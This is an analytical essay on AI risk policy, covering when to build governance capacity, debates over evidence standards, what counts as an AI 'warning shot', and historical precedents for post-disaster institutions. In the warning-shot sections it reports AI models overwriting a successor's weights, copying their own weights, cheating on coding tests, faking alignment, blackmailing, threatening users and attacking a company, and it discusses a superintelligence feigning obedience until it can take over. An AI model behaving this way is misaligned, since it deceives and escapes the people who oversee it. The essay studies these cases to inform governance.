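In the build-or-wait model, all learning happens at one moment. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), it happens gradually. In their model, a planner decides, sector by sector, when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors cannot switch back.

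The planner starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming at some point. If it is coming, it arrives at a steady average rate λ. Each quiet year is mildly reassuring, so μ falls according to

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ, the probability that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, starts at 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot give it up after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 per cent, the planner should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60 years.

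A better technology should spread more slowly if its damage exceeds the benefits of using it. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power. The other is that when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a short delay gives up little of it. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Private firms will adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. A cruder remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and bars the rest until the risk looks smaller. Either policy requires regulators to know roughly where the worst damage would occur. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also considers liability, which makes a developer pay after the harm is done. Liability can deter harm that a developer could afford to pay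 for, but it protects much less against a disaster that would bankrupt any company.

The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many people use the technology. If people discover the harms mainly through use, as Collingridge thought, they learn little by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that adopting the technology in a few sectors as an experiment might then be worthwhile. Their model also omits ways to prevent misuse, and they note that these could make faster adoption the better policy. Preventing misuse is one purpose of governance capacity, so building that capacity early could shorten the 40 or 60 years. Those figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the true values of λ, μ or the damage.

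### The dispute over evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

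In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They want more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and a blueprint that matches possible future conditions to policy responses, similar to if-then commitments. Bommasani and a slightly larger group returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025 with *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper about the role of a leading AI conference, cites both the *Science* article and its opponents.

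In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He said that policy must rest on empirical evidence, but also that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe. Members of Congress who opposed the bill argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The newsletter Transformer replied that nobody should want that kind of evidence, since it would be the catastrophe itself. AISI's more recent Zero Energy tests provide some of the missing evidence on cyberattacks, but not on mass casualties.

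Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest reply to Bommasani's group in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for or taken money from the companies that regulation would affect. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

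Casper and his co-authors compare calls for more proof with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for years used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not show that the article is wrong. The historical comparison is also selective, because the warnings about tobacco and climate change were correct, and a fair test would include false alarms as well.

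Their best argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, such as by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Regulators who understand AI poorly may have reason to postpone a ban, but they have reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the understanding they lack.

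Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. In February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of them, while Britain and the United States each met one by setting up a government institute.

Some proponents of registering models argue that registration would lead to heavier rules only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is too optimistic about how governments work, since agencies and their allies can also push for more power without new evidence. These proponents also call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is too strong. If the threshold is badly chosen, the rule will burden some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, and officials may then trust a register that omits those dangerous projects.

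Even so, the two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani's group also favours a registry, testing, incident reports and monitoring, although it does not say what regulators should do about them. The two sides still disagree mostly over whether to make disclosure compulsory and how much proof a restriction requires.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton disagree more fundamentally with the case for early control. They favor resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over restrictions based on predictions. They write in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), in a passage Casper and his co-authors quote, that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate.

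If that is right, nobody can fill in *p* in the build-or-wait model. But a government still has to decide whether to build, and it can use the model to calculate how low *p* must be for waiting to be the better choice. With *q* = 0.7 and a loss 1,000 times the cost of the capacity, *p* must be below about 1 in 300. Someone who has no idea what *p* is can hardly be confident that it is that low. However, anyone can justify almost any measure this way by inventing an enormous *L*, so the reasoning supports inexpensive precautions that are hard to abuse more than sweeping ones.

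Resilience also depends on governance capacity. Backup systems, trained emergency staff and good monitoring all take time to build, so Narayanan and Kapoor's position is partly about which capacities to build first. Their position is strongest for harms spread across many moderate events and weakest for a single event so destructive that recovery is impossible.

### Capacity and restrictions

Much of the dispute concerns restrictions, but a government can build capacity without imposing any. If it funds a national testing institute and the danger never appears, it has spent money, but society has not given up the technology's benefits, as it might have under restrictions.

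Suppose a government in this model can also spend 0.3 on preparation, such as training staff and drafting laws, instead of 1 on the full capacity. Preparation raises *q* from 0.7 to 0.9, because the remaining work takes less time. With *p* still at 0.1, preparation is the cheapest choice when *L* is between 16 and 61. Below that range it is cheapest to wait until the danger appears, and above it, to build everything now. A sceptic who thinks the loss is too small to justify a full system may therefore have good reason to pay for part of one.

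This answers many of the critics. A government that prepares has not made the highly committal choice that worries Bommasani's group, and it can still change course, as Collingridge advised. Transformer similarly argues for putting a legal framework in place now, because passing a law after the danger appears might take another 24 months, but considers it premature to write specific danger thresholds into law.

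However, the distinction is less clear than it sounds. An inspector's power to enter a laboratory adds to the state's capacity but also burdens the laboratory, even if the inspector finds nothing. Investors may also avoid a field because they expect the state to use its new powers. Powers held in reserve can be abused, so they belong back in *m*.

Governments can also invest early in the wrong part of governance capacity. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on a known one, and recommends early investment in monitoring. Monitoring addresses failures to detect, but it would have done little to help the Cold War powers disarm, which already knew about the danger. Process rules have the same limitation, because they give a government better evidence but not the authority or treaty it may need to act.

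Some decisions cannot be postponed, however well a government prepares. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Esvelt's group showed why that could matter by cheaply retraining an openly released model to help with pandemic agents. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, a government with excellent inspectors would learn of the problem sooner but could not undo the release. In this case the option value comes from delaying publication, which is a restriction that a government would have to impose before the evidence was complete. The critics' demand for a high standard of proof therefore still applies, as does the objection that the proof may come too late.

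## What a warning shot is, and whether one will come in time

Many people who want more proof before they support restrictions on AI expect a warning shot to provide it. A warning shot is an event short of irreversible catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible to people who can act on it. It lengthens the notice time, *N*, because people recognize the danger earlier. It also shortens *D*, the delay before they decide to act, but has less effect on the build time, *B*.

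A warning comes in time only if it arrives at least *D* + *B* before protective measures have to work. Suppose governments need four years to agree on an inspection treaty and set it up. Even a completely convincing event two years before the danger would then come too late for the treaty, though early enough to set up a testing institute.

### Four kinds of event

The reference page *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the first use of the term in AI safety writing to the researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*. Christiano also gives reasons to doubt that a warning would be easy to see. His post describes how people could lose control of AI during what looks like business as usual. In the discussion below the post, he imagines AI systems that learn to produce results people rate as acceptable when they watch them on video. The videos still look fine after things have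 gone badly wrong, and only someone who understood some very complicated facts would notice. He adds that the last period in which people could prevent disaster might seem brief to an onlooker.

Writers now use the term for at least four kinds of event.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | An AI system damages people, property or organizations | In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
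| Near miss | Something goes wrong, but luck or a safeguard prevents the damage | Staff catch a model copying its own weights to an outside server (hypothetical) |
| Demonstrated capability | A system shows that it can do something dangerous | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network on every completed run |
| Laboratory finding | A system misbehaves in a situation that researchers set up to test it | A version of OpenAI's o1 model tried to overwrite the weights of its successor |

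Laboratory findings tend to come earliest and are the easiest to dismiss. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists models that cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their developers' aims and tried to blackmail people. It describes the world's response as "a collective shrug". People could reply that the settings were contrived, that the models misbehaved only a small fraction of the time, or that they were playing a role. A demonstrated capability is harder to dispute, but it shows only what a system can do, which may differ from what it will do. Actual harm is the hardest to deny, but it provides evidence only after someone has been hurt.

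People also disagree about what counts as a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as a public display of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, that falls short of an existential catastrophe. This excludes cases where an obedient AI helps a terrorist. Others reserve the term for events that kill someone or cost millions of dollars. Two people can therefore expect the same events and still disagree about whether there will be a warning shot.

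Near misses give information without the harm, but they are easy to hide. International aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report an AI near miss. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines a near miss, but it lets the developer judge whether the event was serious enough to matter. Unless some other rule applied, a developer could catch a model copying its weights and fix the fault without telling anyone.

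### Is the definition circular?

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that the concept is useful. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* he argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In his view, an event counts as a warning shot only if it convinces people to worry about AI, so a promise to worry after a warning shot is circular.

Branwen's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out. Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch, while fans set Sydney's lines to music. He compares this to adults laughing when a small child coldly threatens to kill them. Adults can safely laugh because nearly all children grow up to be moral, but AI systems have no such record.

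He is right about some definitions. The reference page that traces the term to Christiano defines a warning shot as an AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk. By that definition, every warning shot succeeds in raising concern, and nobody can identify one until people have reacted. A definition that only requires the event to make a danger credible has the same problem in a milder form.

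Safety regulators decide in advance which events must be reported. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the American nuclear regulator, which requires plants to report certain events even if they were never close to causing harm. One criterion is whether particular equipment switched on, by hand or automatically, which an inspector can check without asking whether anyone felt alarmed. A similar list for AI could include any attempt by a model to copy its weights or switch off its monitoring.

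Such a list can help people establish that a warning occurred, even if everyone ignored it. But someone has to write the list before the event, and it does not make anyone heed the warning. Branwen's objection still applies to people who say they will act after a warning shot but refuse to describe one.

### How much an event should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how strongly an event should affect someone's opinion. Let *p* be the probability they gave to the danger beforehand, and let *r* be how many times likelier the event is if the danger is real than if it is not. Their new probability should be

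*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose a person starts with a 10 per cent probability that the danger is real, then sees an event that is three times as likely if it is real as if it is not. The formula gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent. A second, independent event of the same strength would raise this to 50 per cent, and a third to 75 per cent. If the first event was equally likely either way, *r* is 1 and the probability stays at 10 per cent, however shocking the event was.

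This helps to explain why people who have read the same transcripts disagree about Sydney. Someone who thinks that only badly controlled systems threaten people will give *r* a high value, while someone who thinks that any chatbot will occasionally talk like a film villain, because its training text contains so many of them, will put *r* near 1.

It also explains why people gradually get used to warnings. Suppose the first report that a model tried to escape a test had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the danger was real and a 30 per cent chance if it was not. Then *r* is 3, and the report raises our 10 per cent person's estimate to 25 per cent. After a few years of such reports, people expect more of them whether or not the danger is real. If the chance of another report is now 95 per cent if the danger is real and 90 per cent if it is not, that report raises the same person's estimate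 only from 25 to 26 per cent.

Their reasoning is correct up to this point, but they go wrong if a later event is much worse and they treat it as more of the same. A model that escapes from a real company's network is far better evidence than one that fails to escape from an artificial test, but both are easy to describe as "AI tries to escape again". Yudkowsky and Soares expect this mistake. They write that slightly more competent attempts will be old news, and that by the time one works it will be too late.

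Another reason near misses are ambiguous is that each one shows both that things go wrong and that they can go wrong without a disaster. Branwen notes that some people respond to the nuclear near misses of the Cold War with alarm, while others conclude that the danger was exaggerated because nobody has dropped a nuclear weapon on a city since 1945. A standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next near miss becomes a disaster at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* near misses and no disasters. That is 25 per cent after two and about 8 per cent after ten. Survival is therefore reassuring, but if there is one near miss a year, an annual risk of 8 per cent is still terrible. The estimate also assumes that later near misses resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful when AI systems keep improving.

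The absence of a warning is evidence too. Suppose a warning has a 60 per cent chance of appearing by some date if the danger is real and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. Someone who thought the danger 10 per cent likely to be real should raise that to 25 per cent after seeing a warning, and lower it to about 5 per cent if the date passes without one. Anyone who plans to treat an incident as proof of danger has to accept a decade without incidents as some evidence of safety, unless they think the danger would give no sign.

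For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI, to find out what would change their minds. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent track records, gave 0.12 per cent. The two groups then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their beliefs the most.

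The most influential question was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1 to 1 per cent, which implies an *r* of about 10. A series of worsening incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would have raised it only from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent, an *r* of about 2.5.

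Perhaps the sceptics gave more weight to a test result than to 100,000 deaths because they expected such a disaster to provoke a strong response, which would lower the later risk. If so, the small change reflects confidence in governments as well as doubt about the danger. The study is too small for its exact figures to be reliable, but it suggests that an enormous disaster might leave some well-informed people nearly as sceptical as before about the larger danger.

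### Eight conditions for an effective warning

An event can change beliefs without changing policy. Eight conditions affect whether it leads to preventive action. The table applies them to two events that people often expect to serve as warnings: a pandemic started with AI's help, and an AI-driven cyberattack on infrastructure such as power or water supply.

| Condition | Meaning | Pandemic | Infrastructure attack |
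|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible | Plausible |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Uncertain | Probably |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | It creates one distinct moment | Yes | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people it has to persuade | Yes | Uncertain |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful | Probably |
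| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic would be horrifying, but people might never learn that AI had a part in it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help might not look different from any other. An AI company could search its records for the relevant conversations, but it may have deleted them. The attacker may also have split the work among several accounts, or used an openly released model, for which there are no central records.

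Even if investigators proved the connection, the public might want more AI, because researchers would be using it to design vaccines and monitor orders for synthetic DNA. A severe pandemic would also occupy governments for years, while AI development might continue at nearly its usual speed.

An attack on infrastructure would be easier to trace to AI. When attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the code changed so fast that it was clear they were using AI agents. But such attacks may get worse gradually, people have heard warnings about them for years, and they can happen without AI, so the first major AI-driven blackout may look like any other. How viscerally people react to an attack depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on the attackers' technical skill. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused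 queues at American petrol stations and got the White House's attention. By contrast, a 2015 hack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

People angry about an attack may also not blame AI development at all. Companies can argue that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, which is true but incomplete. If a hostile state launched the attack during a wider conflict, people would direct most of their anger at that state.

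The attribution condition requires only that people blame AI, so a blackout that AI did not cause could meet all eight conditions and lead to a policy aimed at the wrong problem. The backlash condition reflects the goal of stopping or restraining AI development. For someone who mainly wants stronger defences against disease, a pandemic that led to better monitoring and vaccine production would be an effective warning even if AI companies prospered from it.

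Listing enough conditions can also make success look unlikely. If each of the eight had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all of them would hold only 17 per cent of the time. But they are not independent, since a sudden event is usually more visceral, and a strong response might not need all eight. There may also be several chances. If five independent events each had a 17 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. The actual figure is probably lower, because whatever makes people ignore one event, such as habituation, will often make them ignore the next.

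People can do more in advance about the last condition than about the others, and part of it is technical. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could work out the probable cause and redesign the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI developers cannot yet trace bad behaviour to its cause inside a model, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. A government that wanted a precise technical fix after an AI accident might find that nobody knew of one.

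### Will one come in time?

Early writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, often assumed that AI would go quickly from seeming safe to causing a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons why this now looks less likely. Developers frequently retrain and replace their models, so a model that expects to lose its current aims has a reason to act before it is strong enough to succeed, and people could see it fail. AI abilities are also uneven. A model can be excellent at programming but poor at judging its own chances, so it may attempt something far beyond its abilities. If progress is slow or stalls for a while, there will be more time for such failures to happen.

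Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems may cause accidents, but they think a superintelligent system would give no warning. Like a crew planning a mutiny, it would have every reason to obey until it was sure of winning. They also think harm does not rise in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about systems at different stages. Whether a warning comes in time depends on how much time separates the last system that fails visibly from the first that can succeed. Suppose the system that succeeds must handle tasks eight times as long as the one that fails visibly can, and that task length is the only obstacle. If the length of task that systems can handle doubles every four months, the gap is three doublings, or one year. That is enough time to write emergency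 rules for companies, but too little for most treaties. The true multiple could be much larger, and physical obstacles could add years.

The argument that there will be no warning at all also assumes that the system has stable aims, an accurate idea of its own strength and the patience to wait. *Preparing for a warning shot* concedes in a note that a model might well wait if it is confident of passing on its aims to its successors. But AI agents have already attacked real companies, so it is hard to maintain that the first visible sign of trouble will be the last. It is more reasonable to fear that people will misread the signs, or that the most capable systems will produce fewer of them. Retraining a model until it behaves well in tests may remove its bad aim or only make that aim harder to detect.

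A clear warning can also push governments in the wrong direction. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the world urgently needs a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might add that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 scared Americans into speeding up their own research, and an impressive foreign AI weapon could easily have the same effect.

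### Is one needed?

Some people who fear AI think governments may act without a disaster. They note that concern has grown for more than fifteen years, especially fast since the start of 2026. Large job losses could turn voters against AI even if no system ever escapes control. They think most people have not paid attention to the danger but would care if they did, and that smaller incidents or public statements can get their attention.

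The most original part of their case is that political leaders will treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power once they understand the danger to themselves. Most of the disasters that eventually led to regulation killed other people, so politicians could wait for public anger before acting. An AI that escaped human control could kill politicians along with everyone else. Governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

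This is a good reason not to assume that action requires a disaster, but the leaders of both superpowers knew that a nuclear war would probably kill them, and they still did not disarm. A leader who fears for their own life has a reason to want the danger gone, but also a reason not to disarm first. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), President Trump opposes an AI slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage.

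Leaders also have to believe the argument. Some critics reply that such beliefs are largely emotional, and that people change them after a vivid experience rather than a chain of reasoning. A film or a detailed scenario might have some of the same effect as a real disaster.

There is some evidence on how well argument works by itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard talk and discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 70 per cent after the event. But people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical of the public. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group,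 while jobs and children were the strongest. This fits the idea that job losses could create political will, though rules that voters demand to protect jobs may do little to stop an AI from escaping.

Neither study looked at national leaders, who have access to classified briefings and may respond differently from voters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", along with enough detail about the danger to write useful rules. A carefully documented laboratory finding might be enough for someone who holds that view.

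### How incidents have affected public opinion

Most American voters wanted AI development to slow down long before agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a July 2023 survey in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 86 per cent believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. A month before the attack, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered. The institute favours caution and commissioned both surveys, so its choice of questions may have influenced the results, but other pollsters have since found majorities that also favour caution.

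Public opinion changed little after the attack. In September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The September poll's margin of error was 3 points. If the August sample was about as large, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 4 points, so opinion may not have changed at all. In the September poll, 55 per cent said a slowdown would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. In October, an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ too much to show a trend since the 72 per cent found in 2023.

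*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes the closest thing to an experiment. Focus group participants continuously rated a script as they listened. In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. It reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified.

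This suggests that an incident can persuade people whom experts do not, if someone tells them about it. The evidence is weak, because the groups were small and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm did not check whether the effect lasted, and people may forget the story by election day.

The July groups also supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A warning shot may therefore not be necessary to win public support for measures of this size. Competition with China is a harder obstacle. In September CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans feared AI would act on its own to harm people, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster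 than China. Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

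## How past accidents and discoveries led to new institutions, or did not

Governments can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they may not adopt a measure even if the public supports it. Political scientists have studied how an issue becomes one of those few, and why some disasters lead to new laws or treaties and others do not.

### Policy windows

The usual starting point is the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon describes three mostly independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work on proposals. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. A policy window is a short period when the three coincide and a large change can pass. Kingdon calls people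 "policy entrepreneurs" if they put time and money into connecting their proposal to a problem while the window is open.

The US Congress had been deadlocked for years over oil spill legislation when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Proposals already existed, and the spill made the problem impossible to ignore and opposition politically damaging. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

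Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of 1972, which describes how organizations make decisions when their goals are unclear. Under this model, organizations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", as quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). For example, an official who has promoted inspections for ten years will probably propose inspections after almost any accident. This can be reasonable, since attention often moves on before anyone can design a remedy from scratch. A proposal therefore usually has to exist before the event.

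Kingdon's theory is widely used but loosely defined. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they cite an earlier review which concluded that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. If a researcher decides that a window was open only after seeing a law pass, the theory can never be proved wrong. Branwen makes a similar complaint about warning shots. Kingdon was also explaining what American officials pay attention to, whereas a treaty needs many governments to agree at once. The three streams are more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict what will happen.

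### Focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland defined the idea precisely enough to study and applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

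Disasters and other shocking events attract attention more easily than they produce new policy. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of these events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups then try to widen the issue or contain it. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a single event seldom creates an opening for policy change, and openings tend to come after experience with the same problem has built up. On very divisive issues, even repeated events may change little. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but do not often lead to new policy, partly because advocates put forward so many rival accounts of the problem.

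Scholars disagree about whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* presents it as a prime example. DeLeo and colleagues think it fits the definition poorly, because it spread over months and affected the whole world, and because health officials knew about it before most of the public did. AI incidents that worsen gradually would fit poorly for similar reasons.

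COVID-19 took over the American political agenda. DeLeo and colleagues list 11 federal laws that Congress passed in response between March and August 2020, including a relief programme of about $2 trillion. These laws paid for tests, care and economic support, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. None tried to change institutions to prevent the next pandemic. The study covers only the first months, when relief was bound to come first, but relief often gets priority after other disasters too.

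### What voters reward

One reason may be that voters reward disaster relief and ignore preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly all of the roughly 3,100 counties, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and planning for earthquakes.

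Counties differ in many ways that affect how they vote, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and removed the effect of anything that moved the whole country in a given year. In simplified form, their model is

vote = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote

Here "vote" is the percentage for the president's party, and each kind of spending is measured as ln(dollars per person + 1). In the fuller version, β₂ is 0.454. If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gains 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. That works out to about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote.

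The estimate for preparedness is −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.07, which rules out a reward close to the size of the one for relief.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent nearly 16 times as much on disaster relief as on preparedness, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million.

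Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals, but collective relief, such as clearing debris from a town, had no detectable effect on votes. This may simply be because people like receiving money. Few preparedness programmes pay individuals, so the data cannot show whether programmes that do would be popular.

Presidents sent more relief to counties that already supported them, and although Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, they could not rule out every kind of political targeting. The $15 figure is an average, so the next project may be worth less than those already funded. The results concern spending on familiar natural hazards, and the politics of AI safety rules, which cost taxpayers little, could differ. But the polls that found majorities for such rules measured approval rather than how people voted, which is what Healy and Malhotra measured, and approval that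 never affects a vote gives politicians little reason to act early.

### Accidents, outbreaks and the ozone hole

International agreements depend on governments as well as voters. The table compares six events that people often cite as precedents.

| Event | Already in place | New agreement or institution | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | National regulator; International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No treaty; an American industry safety body | 9 months for the industry body |
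| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA, with guidelines on reporting and assistance | Two conventions | 5 months |
| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | Framework convention; work on substitutes | Montreal Protocol | 28 months |
| SARS, global alert March 2003 | World Health Organization (WHO); revision of its rules under way | Revised International Health Regulations | 26 months |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | WHO and the revised regulations | No treaty; new WHO emergency programme | About 2 years for the programme |
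| COVID-19, global emergency declared January 2020 | WHO and the revised regulations | Pandemic Agreement | 64 months |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a cooling fault and operator mistakes led to the partial meltdown of a reactor. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter set up a commission, whose report led the nuclear regulator to improve training and emergency planning. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance.

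The Three Mile Island accident did not reveal an urgent need for a treaty, because the harm stayed within the United States and the government told other countries promptly. The National Archives' *International Aspects of the Three Mile Island Incident I* (2018) reproduces a telegram that the State Department sent within hours, asking embassies and consulates from Athens to Tokyo to start notifying their hosts. The IAEA responded with voluntary measures. From 1982 it sent teams to review plant safety at a country's request, and in 1984 and 1985 it issued guidelines on emergency assistance and on which accidents states should report.

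These guidelines mattered after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union kept quiet about the explosion until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. A volume of IAEA documents records that the agency's board decided on 21 May 1986 to seek new agreements. Experts from 62 countries then drafted two conventions within five weeks, according to an article in the IAEA's bulletin. States adopted both on 26 September. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* shows that the first took effect only a month later and now has 136 parties. The second, the United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), took effect the following February.

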